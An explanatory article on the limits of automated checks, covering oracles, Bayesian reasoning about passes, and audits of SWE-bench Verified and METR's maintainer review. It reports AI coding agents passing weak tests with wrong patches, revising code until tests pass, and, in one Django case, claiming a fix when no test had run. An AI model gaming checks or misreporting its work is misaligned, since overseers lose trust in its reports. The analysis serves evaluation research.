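# What passing automated checks does and does not establish about the quality of an output

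## What a check decides and how much a pass should change a judgement

An automated check is a computer procedure that tests a piece of work, such as a program, a mathematical proof or an article, for one stated property and returns pass or fail. Programmers have used such checks for decades, and developers of AI systems now run them in very large numbers to score language models' output and to train new models. People who receive the work often rely on the result because they have no time to read the whole. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) begins with an ordinary case in which an AI agent has finished a change to a codebase, the tests pass, and a reviewer looks over a short list of the altered lines. The records of the run may still not show whether the tests exercised the behaviour that mattered.

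The reviewer wants to know whether the change is good, but the check tests only some narrower property. To judge the change from the result, she has to know exactly what the check tested and how often bad work gets the same result.

### A sorting function and three tests

For example, a teacher wants to print exam marks from lowest to highest, and asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers. Printing the marks in that order is the *purpose* of the request, and the code that comes back is the *output*. The *specification* is the formal or informal statement of what the output should do, here "return the same numbers in ascending order". The *check* consists of three tests. A testing program runs the function on [3, 1, 2], [5, 4] and an empty list, and compares each result with the answer that the test's author wrote down.

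The author's written answer is the test's *oracle*, meaning whatever determines whether the observed behaviour is right for a given input. The check's *scope* is the set of inputs, behaviours and properties it examined. The scope here is very small, since the test used only three lists of at most three items, with no repeated number and no number above 5.

If the function silently drops repeated numbers, it still passes all three tests, but given the marks 62, 55, 62 it returns 55, 62 and loses one pupil's result. A function that compares numbers as text, and so puts 10 before 9, also passes. Each is a *false pass*, an output that passes the check but lacks the quality people take the check to show.

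More lists would expose both mistakes but would not help against a weak oracle. Suppose the test's author replaces the written-out answers with a rule that passes any result in which no number is smaller than the one before it. A function that always returns an empty list will pass on every input. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, make the general point that extra test runs sample more behaviour without verifying the expected outcomes, and that a test can execute a changed line of code without checking what the line does.

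Oracles can also err by failing a correct output. If a test compares printed text and its author typed "1, 2, 3", a correct function that prints "1,2,3" will fail. This is a *false fail*, an output that fails although it has the quality in question. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on patches, which are changes to existing code meant to repair a fault. Of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct, 45 differed in wording from the developers' own repair, so an oracle that accepted only the developers' text would have rejected a quarter of them. Teachers of software testing have older names for the two errors, the miss and the false alarm. Because of these errors, *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* (undated) treats oracles as heuristic devices, which usually help a person decide but sometimes point to the wrong decision.

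An output can also meet its specification without serving the user's purpose. Suppose a function sorts every list correctly but rearranges the original list, so that a teacher's marks no longer line up with the column of names beside them. Keeping the original order was an *unstated requirement*, something the user needs that is missing from both the request and the check. A test derived from the specification alone is unlikely to reveal the damage.

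The check may also not have run properly. Jarmak separates the health of the checking machinery, meaning whether it ran and whether it ran on the right version of the work, from the adequacy of its oracle. Wu and colleagues describe an early evaluation of automatic repair on the PHP interpreter, the program that runs PHP code, in which judging the test results relied partly on the patched interpreter being tested.

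### Other kinds of check

Unlike a test, a *static analysis* tool reads a program's text without running it. It reports patterns that often indicate a defect, such as a variable used before it has a value or user input that reaches a database command unfiltered. It can check code that no test has executed, but only for the kinds of defect on its list.

For a *formal proof*, someone states a property in a logical language, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step from the axioms to that statement. The proof can cover all possible inputs, even if there are infinitely many. But it establishes only the stated property, which may not be the intended one. For example, "the result is in ascending order" can be proved of a function that always returns an empty list. To describe sorting, the statement must also require the result to contain the same numbers as the input, each as often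 as before. The *faithfulness* of a formal statement is the degree to which it matches what its author or user meant.

A proof about a program also rests on assumptions about the machine. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) proves that a short division program is correct, then notes that the proof requires exact integer arithmetic up to twice the number being divided. He also admits a mistake that he and his colleagues made while implementing the programming language ALGOL 60. They had the machine treat two numbers as equal if they differed only in the last digit. As a result, a = b and b = c no longer guaranteed a = c, which programmers rely on without noticing, and the team soon reversed the decision.

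In *claim-by-claim fact checking*, which applies the same idea to prose, a person or program splits an article into individual assertions and compares each with a source. Every assertion can be true even if the article omits the one fact its reader needed. Often the checker gets through only some of the assertions. This is a case of *partial verification*, which means checking only some of an output's properties or claims.

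### What Dijkstra and Weyuker said about testing

The best-known sentence on the limits of tests comes from Dijkstra's notes, where he wrote that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" In the notes, the sentence follows from an argument about a piece of hardware, though people usually quote it as an aphorism. That argument shows what he was and was not claiming.

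Dijkstra's *On the reliability of programs* considers a computer at his university with a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2^54 possible multiplications, at 2^14 a second, would take 2^40 seconds, or about 30,000 years. The machine will therefore perform almost none of them in its working life. Users still need all of them to be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones will be performed, and a programmer who writes "the product of x and y" is reasoning about every case. A feasible sample of tests can miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that one has to stop treating the mechanism as a black box and reason from its internal structure that if certain cases work, the others must work too.

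Dijkstra put it more strongly in his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer* (1972). He called testing a very effective way to show that bugs are present but hopelessly inadequate for showing that they are absent, and held that only a convincing proof can raise confidence in a program significantly. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* (undated) replies that tests do prove the absence of bugs for the inputs they cover, and for a whole function if its possible inputs are few enough to try them all. This is right, and it fits the multiplier example, where complete testing was ruled out because it would have taken 30,000 years.

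Dijkstra assumed that a tester could tell a right product from a wrong one. Elaine Weyuker (1982) drops that assumption in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. She calls a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if a tester would need extraordinary effort to decide whether its output is right. Many programs fit this description because people write them to find answers they do not know. A scientist who could say independently what a large simulation ought to produce would hardly need to run it. Testers of such programs instead compare the output with that of a second, independently written program, try simplified cases with known answers, or reject results that are plainly impossible. These methods catch errors, but they do not settle whether a plausible-looking result is correct. For example, two programmers who misread the problem in the same way will produce two programs that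 agree.

### The value of a pass

If a pass is usually less than proof, how much is it worth? Probability theory gives an exact answer once somebody supplies three numbers. Fix one meaning of "good", for example "meets the specification on every input". Let p, the prior, be the probability that an output is good before the check runs. Let t be the pass rate of good outputs and f the pass rate of bad ones. An output is good and passes with probability t·p. It is bad and passes with probability f·(1−p). No other route leads to a pass, so the good share of everything that passes is

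P(good | pass) = t·p / (t·p + f·(1−p)).

This is Bayes' rule. As an invented example, suppose t = 0.97, so the check wrongly fails 3 in 100 good outputs, and f = 0.30, so it passes 30 in 100 bad ones. Of 1,000 outputs from a fairly strong source, with p = 0.6, 600 are good and 582 of those pass, while 400 are bad and 120 of those pass. So 582 of the 702 passing outputs, or 83%, are good. With a weak source or a hard task, where p = 0.1, 97 of the 100 good outputs pass, but so do 270 of the 900 bad ones, so only 97 of the 367 passing outputs, or 26%, are good. An output that passes this check is therefore probably good in the first case but probably bad in the second.

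The rule is easier to remember in terms of odds, which are the probability of good divided by the probability of bad. A pass multiplies the odds by t/f, which is 3.2 with the invented numbers. A fail multiplies them by (1−t)/(1−f), which here means dividing by 23. A fail therefore changes the odds far more than a pass does, so Dijkstra's remark holds as a matter of degree. If good outputs never fail (t = 1), one failure proves that the output is bad, whereas a pass multiplies the odds only by 1/f, which is finite unless f is zero.

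When good outputs are rare, f matters much more than t. *The First Positive* (2022) works through a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. Having the condition corresponds to an output being good, and testing positive corresponds to passing the check. If the test finds every case and never gives a false positive, a positive result is always right. If it gives a false positive for one healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are right. Lowering t from 100% to 90% as well reduces that only to 4.5%. Someone who wants to know how much a pass should change their judgement should therefore first ask how often bad outputs pass. Researchers have measured this for test suites on coding patches.

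The same check has different pass rates for different meanings of "good". If "good" means readable, and clear and muddled sorting functions pass the three tests equally often, then t = f and P(good | pass) = p, so a pass leaves the prior unchanged. In practice the rates may differ a little, since careful programmers tend to write code that is both correct and readable. With invented rates of 0.80 for readable code and 0.70 for unreadable code, a pass justifies raising a prior of 0.50 to 0.53. *False confidence* is a larger rise in belief about an unchecked property than the pass warrants. AI judges, which are language models asked to rate or accept another system's output, may be as prone to it as people.

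| Pass rate of bad outputs, f (invented; t = 0.97 throughout) | P(good) after a pass, prior 0.6 | P(good) after a pass, prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The rates also depend on how the output was produced. Many coding systems revise their code after a failing test and try again until the test passes. If a system hands over only work that passes, all of its output arrives with a pass, whether good or bad, so t and f are both 1 and the verdict adds nothing to what one knew about the system. The tests may have greatly improved the work by guiding the revisions, but the prior already includes that improvement. This is why Wu and colleagues separate tests that were visible during the search for a repair from evidence held back for the final assessment. Evaluators call this held-back evidence *hidden tests*, meaning tests used for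 grading that the system producing the output could not see.

### Three hundred tests without a failure

Applying Bayes' rule requires an estimate of f, which often nobody has. Testing on randomly drawn inputs can put an upper bound on a program's failure rate without one. Suppose a program fails on a share q of its users' inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random from the same stream. The chance that all n succeed is (1−q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With n = 300 the bound is 1%, meaning that a program that fails on more than 1% of inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests.

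Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, since surgeons may be tempted to report that a complication they have never seen does not happen. After 60 operations without a complication, a surgeon can be 95% confident only that the complication rate is no higher than 5%. Ruling out lower rates takes proportionally more tests. It takes 3,000 tests without a failure to rule out failure rates above one in a thousand, and three million to rule out rates above one in a million.

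The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that the failure rate is below 1%, which again requires a prior. Even among priors meant to assume nothing, the choice affects the answer. After 300 clean tests, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of 0.33%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for representing ignorance, gives 0.17%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues for using a prior that reflects what one actually knows, and warns that a cautious upper bound can mislead when used in a further calculation. In the medical test, which had no false positives in 13,000, neither zero nor the rule-of-three limit of 3/13,000 is a sensible best estimate of the false-positive rate. Assuming zero makes a positive result certain to be correct, while assuming the limit makes it correct 1.7% of the time.

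In practice, the rule of three goes wrong more because the cases don't come "from the same stream" than because of the arithmetic. If the function that drops repeated numbers is tested on 300 random lists, each of five whole numbers between one and a million, repeats are so rare that it will pass all 300 with a probability of about 99.7%. The rule would then seem to put its failure rate below 1%. But the teacher has 30 pupils and marks from 1 to 100. Even if the marks were spread evenly, more than 99 class lists in 100 would contain a repeat, and the function would get every one of those wrong. The bound was correct for the kind of list the tester drew, but it doesn't apply to the teacher's lists, which are of a different kind.

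A tester hunting for bugs would have tried a list with repeats early on, along with negative numbers and a list already in order. Choosing unusual inputs is a better way to find faults, but it does not give a failure rate, because the inputs do not appear in the proportions they would in ordinary use. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare AI systems, also need to reflect actual use. Jarmak argues that a passing score supports a claim about capability only if the benchmark's tasks match the intended work, the system had not seen the solutions beforehand, and the oracle rejects wrong answers.

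### When a pass is strong evidence

A pass can be strong evidence. In the last row of the table, where one bad output in a hundred passes, a pass raises the probability that an output is good from 0.1 to 0.92. Dijkstra's claim that only proof raises confidence significantly therefore looks too strong, at least for a user who can live with an occasional failure. The claim looks more plausible for parts of large systems. Dijkstra points out that if each of N components is right with probability p, the whole is right with probability p^N. If a program has 100 components and each is right with probability 0.99, the program is right with probability 0.37.

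There are several ways to lower f, the probability that a wrong output passes. One is to combine independent checks, because their pass rates multiply. With the invented rates of 0.97 and 0.30, passing one check raises a prior of 0.6 to 0.83, and passing two raises it to 0.94. Independence is hard to achieve, however. If a model misreads a request, the tests it writes may share the misreading with the code, as Wu and colleagues note of newly generated tests. Knowledge of the output's structure can establish more than any number of extra samples. For example, some sorting programs consist of a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares two positions and swaps their contents if they are out of order. A theorem shows that if such a program correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones of a given length, it correctly sorts every list of that length. For ten items, passing all 1,024 of these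 tests therefore proves that the program sorts correctly. This proof combines testing with the kind of reasoning from structure that Dijkstra asked for.

For some tasks, the oracle takes little enough computing to run on every result. The teacher's computer can check each time that the printed list is in ascending order and contains exactly the marks that went in. A pass then establishes that the list meets the specification, though the function might still sort other lists incorrectly.

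Even a mediocre check saves a lot of reading. The weak source produces 100 good outputs in 1,000, and someone who ignores the check has to read all 1,000 to find them. If she reads only the outputs that pass, she finds 97 of the 100 by reading 367 outputs when f = 0.30, or 106 when f = 0.01.

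## Coding patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks that OpenAI published in 2024, and it became one of the most widely used measures of how well AI systems write code. Each task comes from the history of an open-source project written in Python. The AI system receives the project's code from before the developers fixed a particular fault, along with the *issue*, the report describing that fault. It returns a patch, which hidden tests grade. It does not see the *reference patch*, which is the developers' own fix.

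The 500 tasks come from twelve projects, and nearly half of the tasks (231) come from Django, a framework for building websites. Most of the repairs are small. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median reference patch adds four lines and removes two, and the benchmark labels 455 of the tasks as taking a developer less than an hour.

### Two groups of tests

*Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes how the grading program applies the system's patch, restores any test files that the developers changed along with their fix, and then adds the developers' new tests. The program runs the tests and reads the printed log to see which ones passed.

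The tests fall into two groups. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch, so they check the requested change. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the reference patch, so they check that existing behavior still works. A patch resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 50 pass-to-pass tests, so usually only a single test checks whether the system made the change requested in the issue.

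That one test is known to distinguish the old code from the developers' fix. But as Wu and colleagues point out, it may check only one example of the requirement. Nobody selected it for its ability to distinguish the developers' fix from someone else's incorrect one.

### The Django flush repair

Django's command-line tools print through an object called OutputWrapper, which passes text to an underlying output such as the terminal. Programs often hold text in memory and send it in batches. *Flushing* an output sends any text still waiting. In task Django 13516, flushing the wrapper did nothing because the wrapper never passed the request on to the underlying output. A command that printed "Working...", flushed, and started a long job could therefore leave the user looking at an empty screen.

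Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, gave this task to two open models, each under two sets of instructions. Qwen3-Coder-30B produced the same patch both times. The patch added a call to the underlying flush at the end of the wrapper's *write* method but did not fix the wrapper's own *flush* method.

The official test replaces the underlying output with a stand-in that records the calls it receives. It then takes four steps.

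| Step in the test | Underlying output, developers' repair | Underlying output, Qwen's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Write "Working..." | Receives text | Receives text, then a flush |
| Flush the wrapper | Receives a flush | Receives nothing |
| Write "OK" | Receives text | Receives text, then a flush |
| Assert that the underlying output received a flush | True | True |

The test passes if a flush happened at any time. Gao traced the calls and found that both flushes under Qwen's patch came from the writes, and none came from the line that flushes the wrapper. Gao then wrote a stricter version of the test that clears the record after the first write and flushes the wrapper. Qwen's patch failed this version, and the developers' repair passed.

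Qwen's patch also causes a crash when Django writes to an output object that has no flush method, which Django had previously accepted. The wrapper calls flush without checking that it exists. The developers' repair checks first, and so does the one from the other model, Devstral Small 2, which passed every test. None of the further official tests that Gao ran on Qwen's patch caught the crash.

The old code fails this test, so passing it does show that the patch changed the behavior. Text written through the patched wrapper now triggers a flush, which would probably satisfy a user who only wanted to see "Working..." in time. But calling flush, the operation the issue was about, still does not cause a flush.

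The test is weaker still. The developers' repair passed even after Gao deleted the explicit flush from the test, because Python flushes the wrapper when discarding it. The assertion finally failed when Gao bypassed the wrapper's writes, left out the explicit flush and kept the wrapper in memory.

Running the official test more often would not distinguish Qwen's patch from Devstral's. The old code fails the test, while the reference patch and both models' patches pass it. Any rule based only on these results must give the two models' patches the same verdict, even though only one of them is correct.

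Gao studied how wrong patches come to pass tests, using 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks. Gao chose the cases for this purpose, so the study gives no estimate of how common such patches are.

### How many passing patches fail a stricter test

Ma and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8, a model that Anthropic released in 2026, on all 500 tasks, and 85.0% of its patches passed the hidden tests. For each passing patch, a language model then tried to write a new test that Claude's patch would fail and the reference patch would pass. After excluding the patches for which it succeeded, 58.2% of the 500 tasks still had a passing patch.

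Of the patches for 500 tasks, 425 (85.0%) passed the hidden tests and 291 (58.2%) survived the audit. The audit therefore overturned 134 patches, which is 31.5% of those that passed. Ma and colleagues write that it overturned 26.8% of the passing patches, but that figure is 134 as a percentage of all 500 tasks.

These counts also give a rough estimate of how often bad work passes, which is the most important number for applying Bayes' rule here. Suppose for now that a patch is good if it survived the audit. Then 134 bad patches passed the hidden tests, and at most 75 bad patches failed them, because only 75 patches failed. The hidden tests therefore passed at least 134 of 209 bad patches, or 64%. If no good patch failed, learning that one of Claude's patches had passed raised the probability that it was good from 58% to 68%.

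That is a small gain from a median of 51 tests, and it is specific to this model. A strong model's bad patches probably fix the reported example but go wrong elsewhere, so a single test of that example is unlikely to catch them. A weaker model's bad patches may fail much more often.

Earlier audits reached similar conclusions. UTBoost, a re-audit from 2025, found 345 patches that SWE-bench's grading had wrongly marked as passing. Those patches came from older systems, so the count is now mainly of historical interest. Some of the wrong verdicts came from errors in the program that reads the test log, not from weak tests. Wu and colleagues report that correcting that program was enough to change the outcome for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

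### When a difference from the reference patch is a defect

The auditor in *SWE-PROOF* searched for inputs on which two patches behave differently, but such a difference doesn't show whether either patch fixes the issue, which is what a user wants to know. Suppose an issue says only that a program must not crash on an empty file name. One patch prints an error message and another returns an empty result. Each patch would fail a test derived from the other, though the issue gives no reason to prefer either.

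The Django patch is clearly wrong, since it doesn't meet the terms of the issue and crashes on outputs that used to work. Many other patches are harder to judge. Wu and colleagues describe an audit called PatchDiff, which examined 877 passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified. Running all of the developers' available tests, not just the ones used for grading, showed that 68 of the patches (8%) were wrong. Newly generated tests found suspicious differences from the reference patch in 260 (30%), which is close to the rate at which Claude's patches fell. Reviewers compared 77 of the suspicious patches with what the issues required. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide on the remaining 51.

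If the same proportions held for the 134 patches overturned in *SWE-PROOF*, which is a guess, about 38 of them would be clearly wrong, or 9% of the passing patches. Counting the undecided ones as wrong too would bring the share back to 30%. Even at 9%, the hidden tests would have passed at least a third of the bad patches (38 of 113).

Another project, SWE-ABS, shows that strengthened tests can be too strict. Its team generated additional tests using the reference patch, then inspected all 500 tasks. In 53 of them, a new test depended on some peculiarity of the reference patch. After the team revised or removed those tests, 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches (about 20%) failed. These audits used different systems and standards, so averaging their rates would mean little. None of them supports treating a pass on SWE-bench Verified as near-proof of a correct repair. However, differences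 from the reference patch are not enough evidence to claim that a third of passing patches are defective.

### Replacing the tests with a proof

Formal proofs seem a natural remedy for tests that cover too few cases, and Ma and colleagues built a proof for each of the 500 tasks. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off parts of a histogram because it computed the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires every point to lie within the four edges and each edge to touch some point. Without the second requirement, a program that drew a frame much larger than the histogram would satisfy the specification.

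The language models that wrote the specifications were given the reference patch and the hidden tests. Ma and colleagues accepted a specification only if a correct implementation satisfied it and the old, faulty code did not. Automated auditors also tried to write incorrect programs that would satisfy it.

They then varied what Claude Opus 4.8 received. The table gives averages over three verification programs where the setting involved one.

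| What the agent had besides the issue and the code | Tasks resolved under the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 84.8% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and the correct formal specification | 95.1% |

The correct specification added ten percentage points. About three of them may come from showing the agent which functions need changing. Some of the rest may come from settling what the issue left vague, because the people who built the specifications could consult the hidden tests and the agent could not. Ma and colleagues screened the specifications for hints about the fix beyond what the issue disclosed. They allowed documented exceptions, but for Lean, one of the three verifiers, these covered only 11 tasks and could account for at most two points.

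An agent gained nothing from having to write its own specification. To find out why, Ma and colleagues asked the model for specifications alone and had three automated auditors try to refute each one. The auditors failed to refute only 56% of them. The specifications were rarely wrong about the functions they covered, and they nearly always excluded the old bug. The most common fault, which the auditors found in 42.5% of the specifications, was a lack of faithfulness, meaning that they described only part of the behaviour the issue required. An agent that has understood only half of an issue can therefore specify that half and correctly prove that its patch satisfies the specification.

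Another result fits this explanation. Agents that knew where the fix belonged and also wrote and verified their own specification succeeded on 91.1% of tasks, compared with 88.2% for agents that knew only the location. The agents that wrote specifications did better under stricter scoring, since their proof also had to succeed and the proved program had to match the patch. Knowing which functions are in scope may keep an agent from leaving some of them out of its specification.

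The audit results also correlated with whether the task was resolved. In runs where the agent wrote both a specification and a patch, the auditors rejected 92% of the specifications from unresolved tasks, but they still rejected 51% of those from resolved ones.

A proof therefore moves the weak point from the choice of test inputs to the wording of the specification, a difficulty that mathematicians who use proof checkers also face. It also assumes that the Python patch was translated correctly into the verifier's language and that the stated assumptions about the functions it calls are true. Ma and colleagues tested both assumptions extensively with random inputs and automated auditors, but they say that the step from a verified program to a resolved issue is not itself proved. This kind of specification also cannot capture some changes. For 22 of 266 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor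 benchmark, the developers had mostly renamed or moved code, so the old and new versions compute the same values.

Their claim that only formal specifications close the gap left by tests is less secure. Agents given a correct specification in structured English passed the hidden tests on 97.8% of tasks, but the auditor's refutations lowered that to 80.0%. With formal specifications, requiring successful verification lowered the pass rate by only 0.9 points. The two checks differed in scope, though, because the auditor could refute a patch from the English group for any difference from the reference patch, while the verifier checked only behaviour that the specification mentions. Running the same audit on both groups would have made a fairer comparison.

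### Patches found by searching for a pass

In the cases so far, the system produced its patches without seeing the hidden tests used to grade them. Passing a test is weaker evidence that a patch is correct when the system used that test to find the patch.

Researchers met this problem long before language models could write code. Early automatic repair tools generated many small changes to a faulty program and kept those that passed its tests. In 2015 Qi and colleagues re-ran archived patches from such tools. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, some of the patches had not really produced the intended test results, and others passed the tests but broke the program's intended functionality. Researchers call the second problem *overfitting*, meaning that the patch works on the tests used to select it but does not generalise to other inputs.

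An example with invented numbers shows why an automated search often returns a wrong patch that passes the tests. Suppose one candidate change in a thousand is a true repair, true repairs always pass, and one wrong change in a hundred also passes. Among 100,000 candidates, 100 true repairs and 999 wrong changes will pass. A program that stops at its first pass will therefore return a wrong patch about ten times out of eleven, and it is almost certain to find a passing patch within a thousand candidates. Passing the same tests would be strong evidence if a programmer who is usually right had written the patch, but the search tests far more wrong patches than such a programmer would write.

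Long and Rinard found the same imbalance in practice when they examined the candidate patches available to two later repair systems, SPR and Prophet. Wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Letting the systems consider more kinds of change could make them deliver fewer correct repairs, because they found a wrong but passing patch first.

A coding agent reads the error message and revises its patch, which may fix the real fault or only get the patch past the test. Wu and colleagues report an experiment that examined this on 449 tasks, using two older models and automatically generated tests. Of the first patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 passed the generated tests, and 50 of those failed the withheld evaluation. After rounds of revision, 251 passed, and 64 of those failed. Revision thus raised the number of passing patches by 22 and the number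 of wrong ones among them by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 13. Revision produced some additional correct patches, but a pass obtained that way was much less reliable than a pass on the first attempt.

Agents also run a project's existing tests while they work, and Yang and colleagues compared those results with the hidden tests. In 893 runs of the open model Qwen3.6-27B, they checked the patch as it stood when the agent first saw its own tests pass. In 52% of the runs, the agent had picked the test file that holds the hidden tests during grading, but 28% of those patches still failed the hidden tests. The agent's copy of the file lacks the developers' new tests, so a pass mostly shows that older behaviour has survived. When the agent ran other project tests or only its own script, 40% of the patches failed.

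The agents often kept working after that first pass, so these are not failure rates for finished patches. But the extra work seldom fixed a bad patch. With the simpler of the two agent programs that Yang and colleagues used, 25–34% of the runs that got a pass did so with a patch that failed the hidden tests, and only 2–6% went on to produce a correct one.

An agent may also claim success when no test has run. In one of Gao's cases, Devstral edited a Django function and used a name that the file didn't define. The test runner calls that function at startup, so it crashed before reaching either of the two requested tests, but Devstral reported the issue as fixed.

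### Correct patches that fail

The hidden tests can also reject good work. One SWE-bench Verified task concerns a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn that returns a list of thresholds. In the issue, the reporter proposes capping the thresholds at one. The developers instead set the first threshold to infinity, and the hidden test requires that value, so a system that follows the reporter's proposal fails. The word "infinity" does not appear in the issue.

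OpenAI looked for such cases in SWE-bench Verified in 2026. It selected 138 tasks on which its models had performed inconsistently over repeated runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. According to Wu and colleagues, the audit found tests that accept only one implementation, as well as requirements that the issue never mentions. Because OpenAI picked tasks that models struggled with, the results show how such failures arise but not how often they occur in the whole benchmark.

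OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review in which agents investigated and a researcher made the final judgement found 200 broken tasks, while a review by five engineers per task found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

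Two of the four main kinds of fault directly produce false fails: tests that enforce unstated implementation details, and task descriptions that omit something the tests require. Misleading descriptions, the third kind, can too. Only the fourth, tests with low coverage, lets incomplete fixes through, and the engineers chose that label for 9.4% of the benchmark. This doesn't show that false passes are rarer than false fails, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which can reveal false fails but not false passes. OpenAI also has an interest in the matter, since the benchmark scores its own models.

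Models can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on the 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of them are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed unstated details from conventions in the surrounding code, seen the developers' solutions during training, or passed because the tests checked too little.

Both kinds of error have the same cause. The developers wrote most of these tests to confirm a change they had just made, for colleagues who had followed the discussion, so they had no reason to allow for other correct solutions or to guard against mistakes they had not made.

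## Patches that pass the tests and are refused by maintainers

In an open-source project, a *maintainer*, one of the people who look after the code, reads a proposed patch and either merges it, which means adding it to the main version, or asks for corrections. Passing the tests isn't enough for a merge, because she wants the patch to fix the issue and also has to maintain the code afterwards. SWE-bench Verified omits this review and scores a patch only by whether it passes the hidden tests.

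In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a study of how maintainers judge such patches. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR's counts for each model add up to 265 patches that had passed the hidden tests. The other 31 match the number of failed patches that maintainers reviewed in a pilot and a later check.

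The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do, in private copies of each project restored to its state at the time of the issue. METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests but not who had written them. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. METR mixed the AI patches with 47 of the developers' own fixes, which the projects had merged.

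### The human baseline

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, or about 32 of the 47. All 47 had once satisfied a maintainer of the same project, so a refusal depends on the reviewer as well as the patch.

METR corrects for this by treating 68% as the score of work known to be good enough and dividing each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the issues, with patches that failed the tests counted as refused, the model's normalised score is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

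On average, the normalised acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the share of patches that passed the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without normalisation the gap was 34.9 points.

Both figures are averages over all the issues, including those where the model failed the tests. The two gaps can also be used to estimate the acceptance rate among patches that passed, which is the relevant rate for judging a passing patch. The gaps differ by 10.7 points only because METR divided the acceptance rate by 0.68, the rate for human patches, in one of them. This implies that maintainers accepted about 23% of all AI patches and that about 58% passed the tests, so maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the passing AI patches. Dividing that by the human baseline gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 58%, so even a reviewer without noise would refuse about 42% of passing patches. METR summarizes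 this share as roughly half.

The division allows for reviewers refusing good work but not for their accepting bad work, which also happens. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' repairs that were meant to make programs faster, and found that 9 of 30 merged repairs brought no significant gain or made things worse. If METR's maintainers accepted one in ten of the unacceptable patches (an invented rate), the share of passing patches that deserved merging would be about 50%, not 58%. The baseline is also uncertain. It rests on 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the share of passing AI patches that deserved merging anywhere from 73% down to 49%. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty.

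A more lenient standard narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and they put 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way there. Many of their refusals of human patches were therefore over finishing touches. When METR counted every test-passing patch rated at 80% or more as a success, the unnormalised gap was still 23.8 points.

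Passing the tests was still evidence that a patch was acceptable. METR checked failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. METR did not choose these patches at random, but if about 4% of failed patches are acceptable, passing raised the chance of acceptance from about 24% to 39%, while failing lowered it to 4%.

### Whether the gap is growing

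The models' acceptance rate among maintainers improved more slowly than their pass rate on the tests. The difference was 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, and METR calls this weak evidence. The size of the difference depends heavily on which models and projects are included.

| Data included | Average gap, in points (standard error) | Growth of the gap, in points a year (standard error) |
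|---|---|---|
| All three projects, five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Without GPT-5 | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row. Pytest had only one reviewer, so the size of its gap may reflect the project's standards or that reviewer's strictness.

METR also expressed the gap in terms of *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by maintainers. Both values are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks fall in a narrow range of lengths.

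### Reasons for refusal

Maintainers gave the main reason for each refusal. They chose *core functionality* if the patch did not properly fix the issue, *breaks other code* if it damaged something else, and *code quality* if, for example, it was long-winded or did not follow the project's standards. The acceptance rate barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many patches went from failing the tests to passing them and falling short only on quality. GPT-5 did markedly worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

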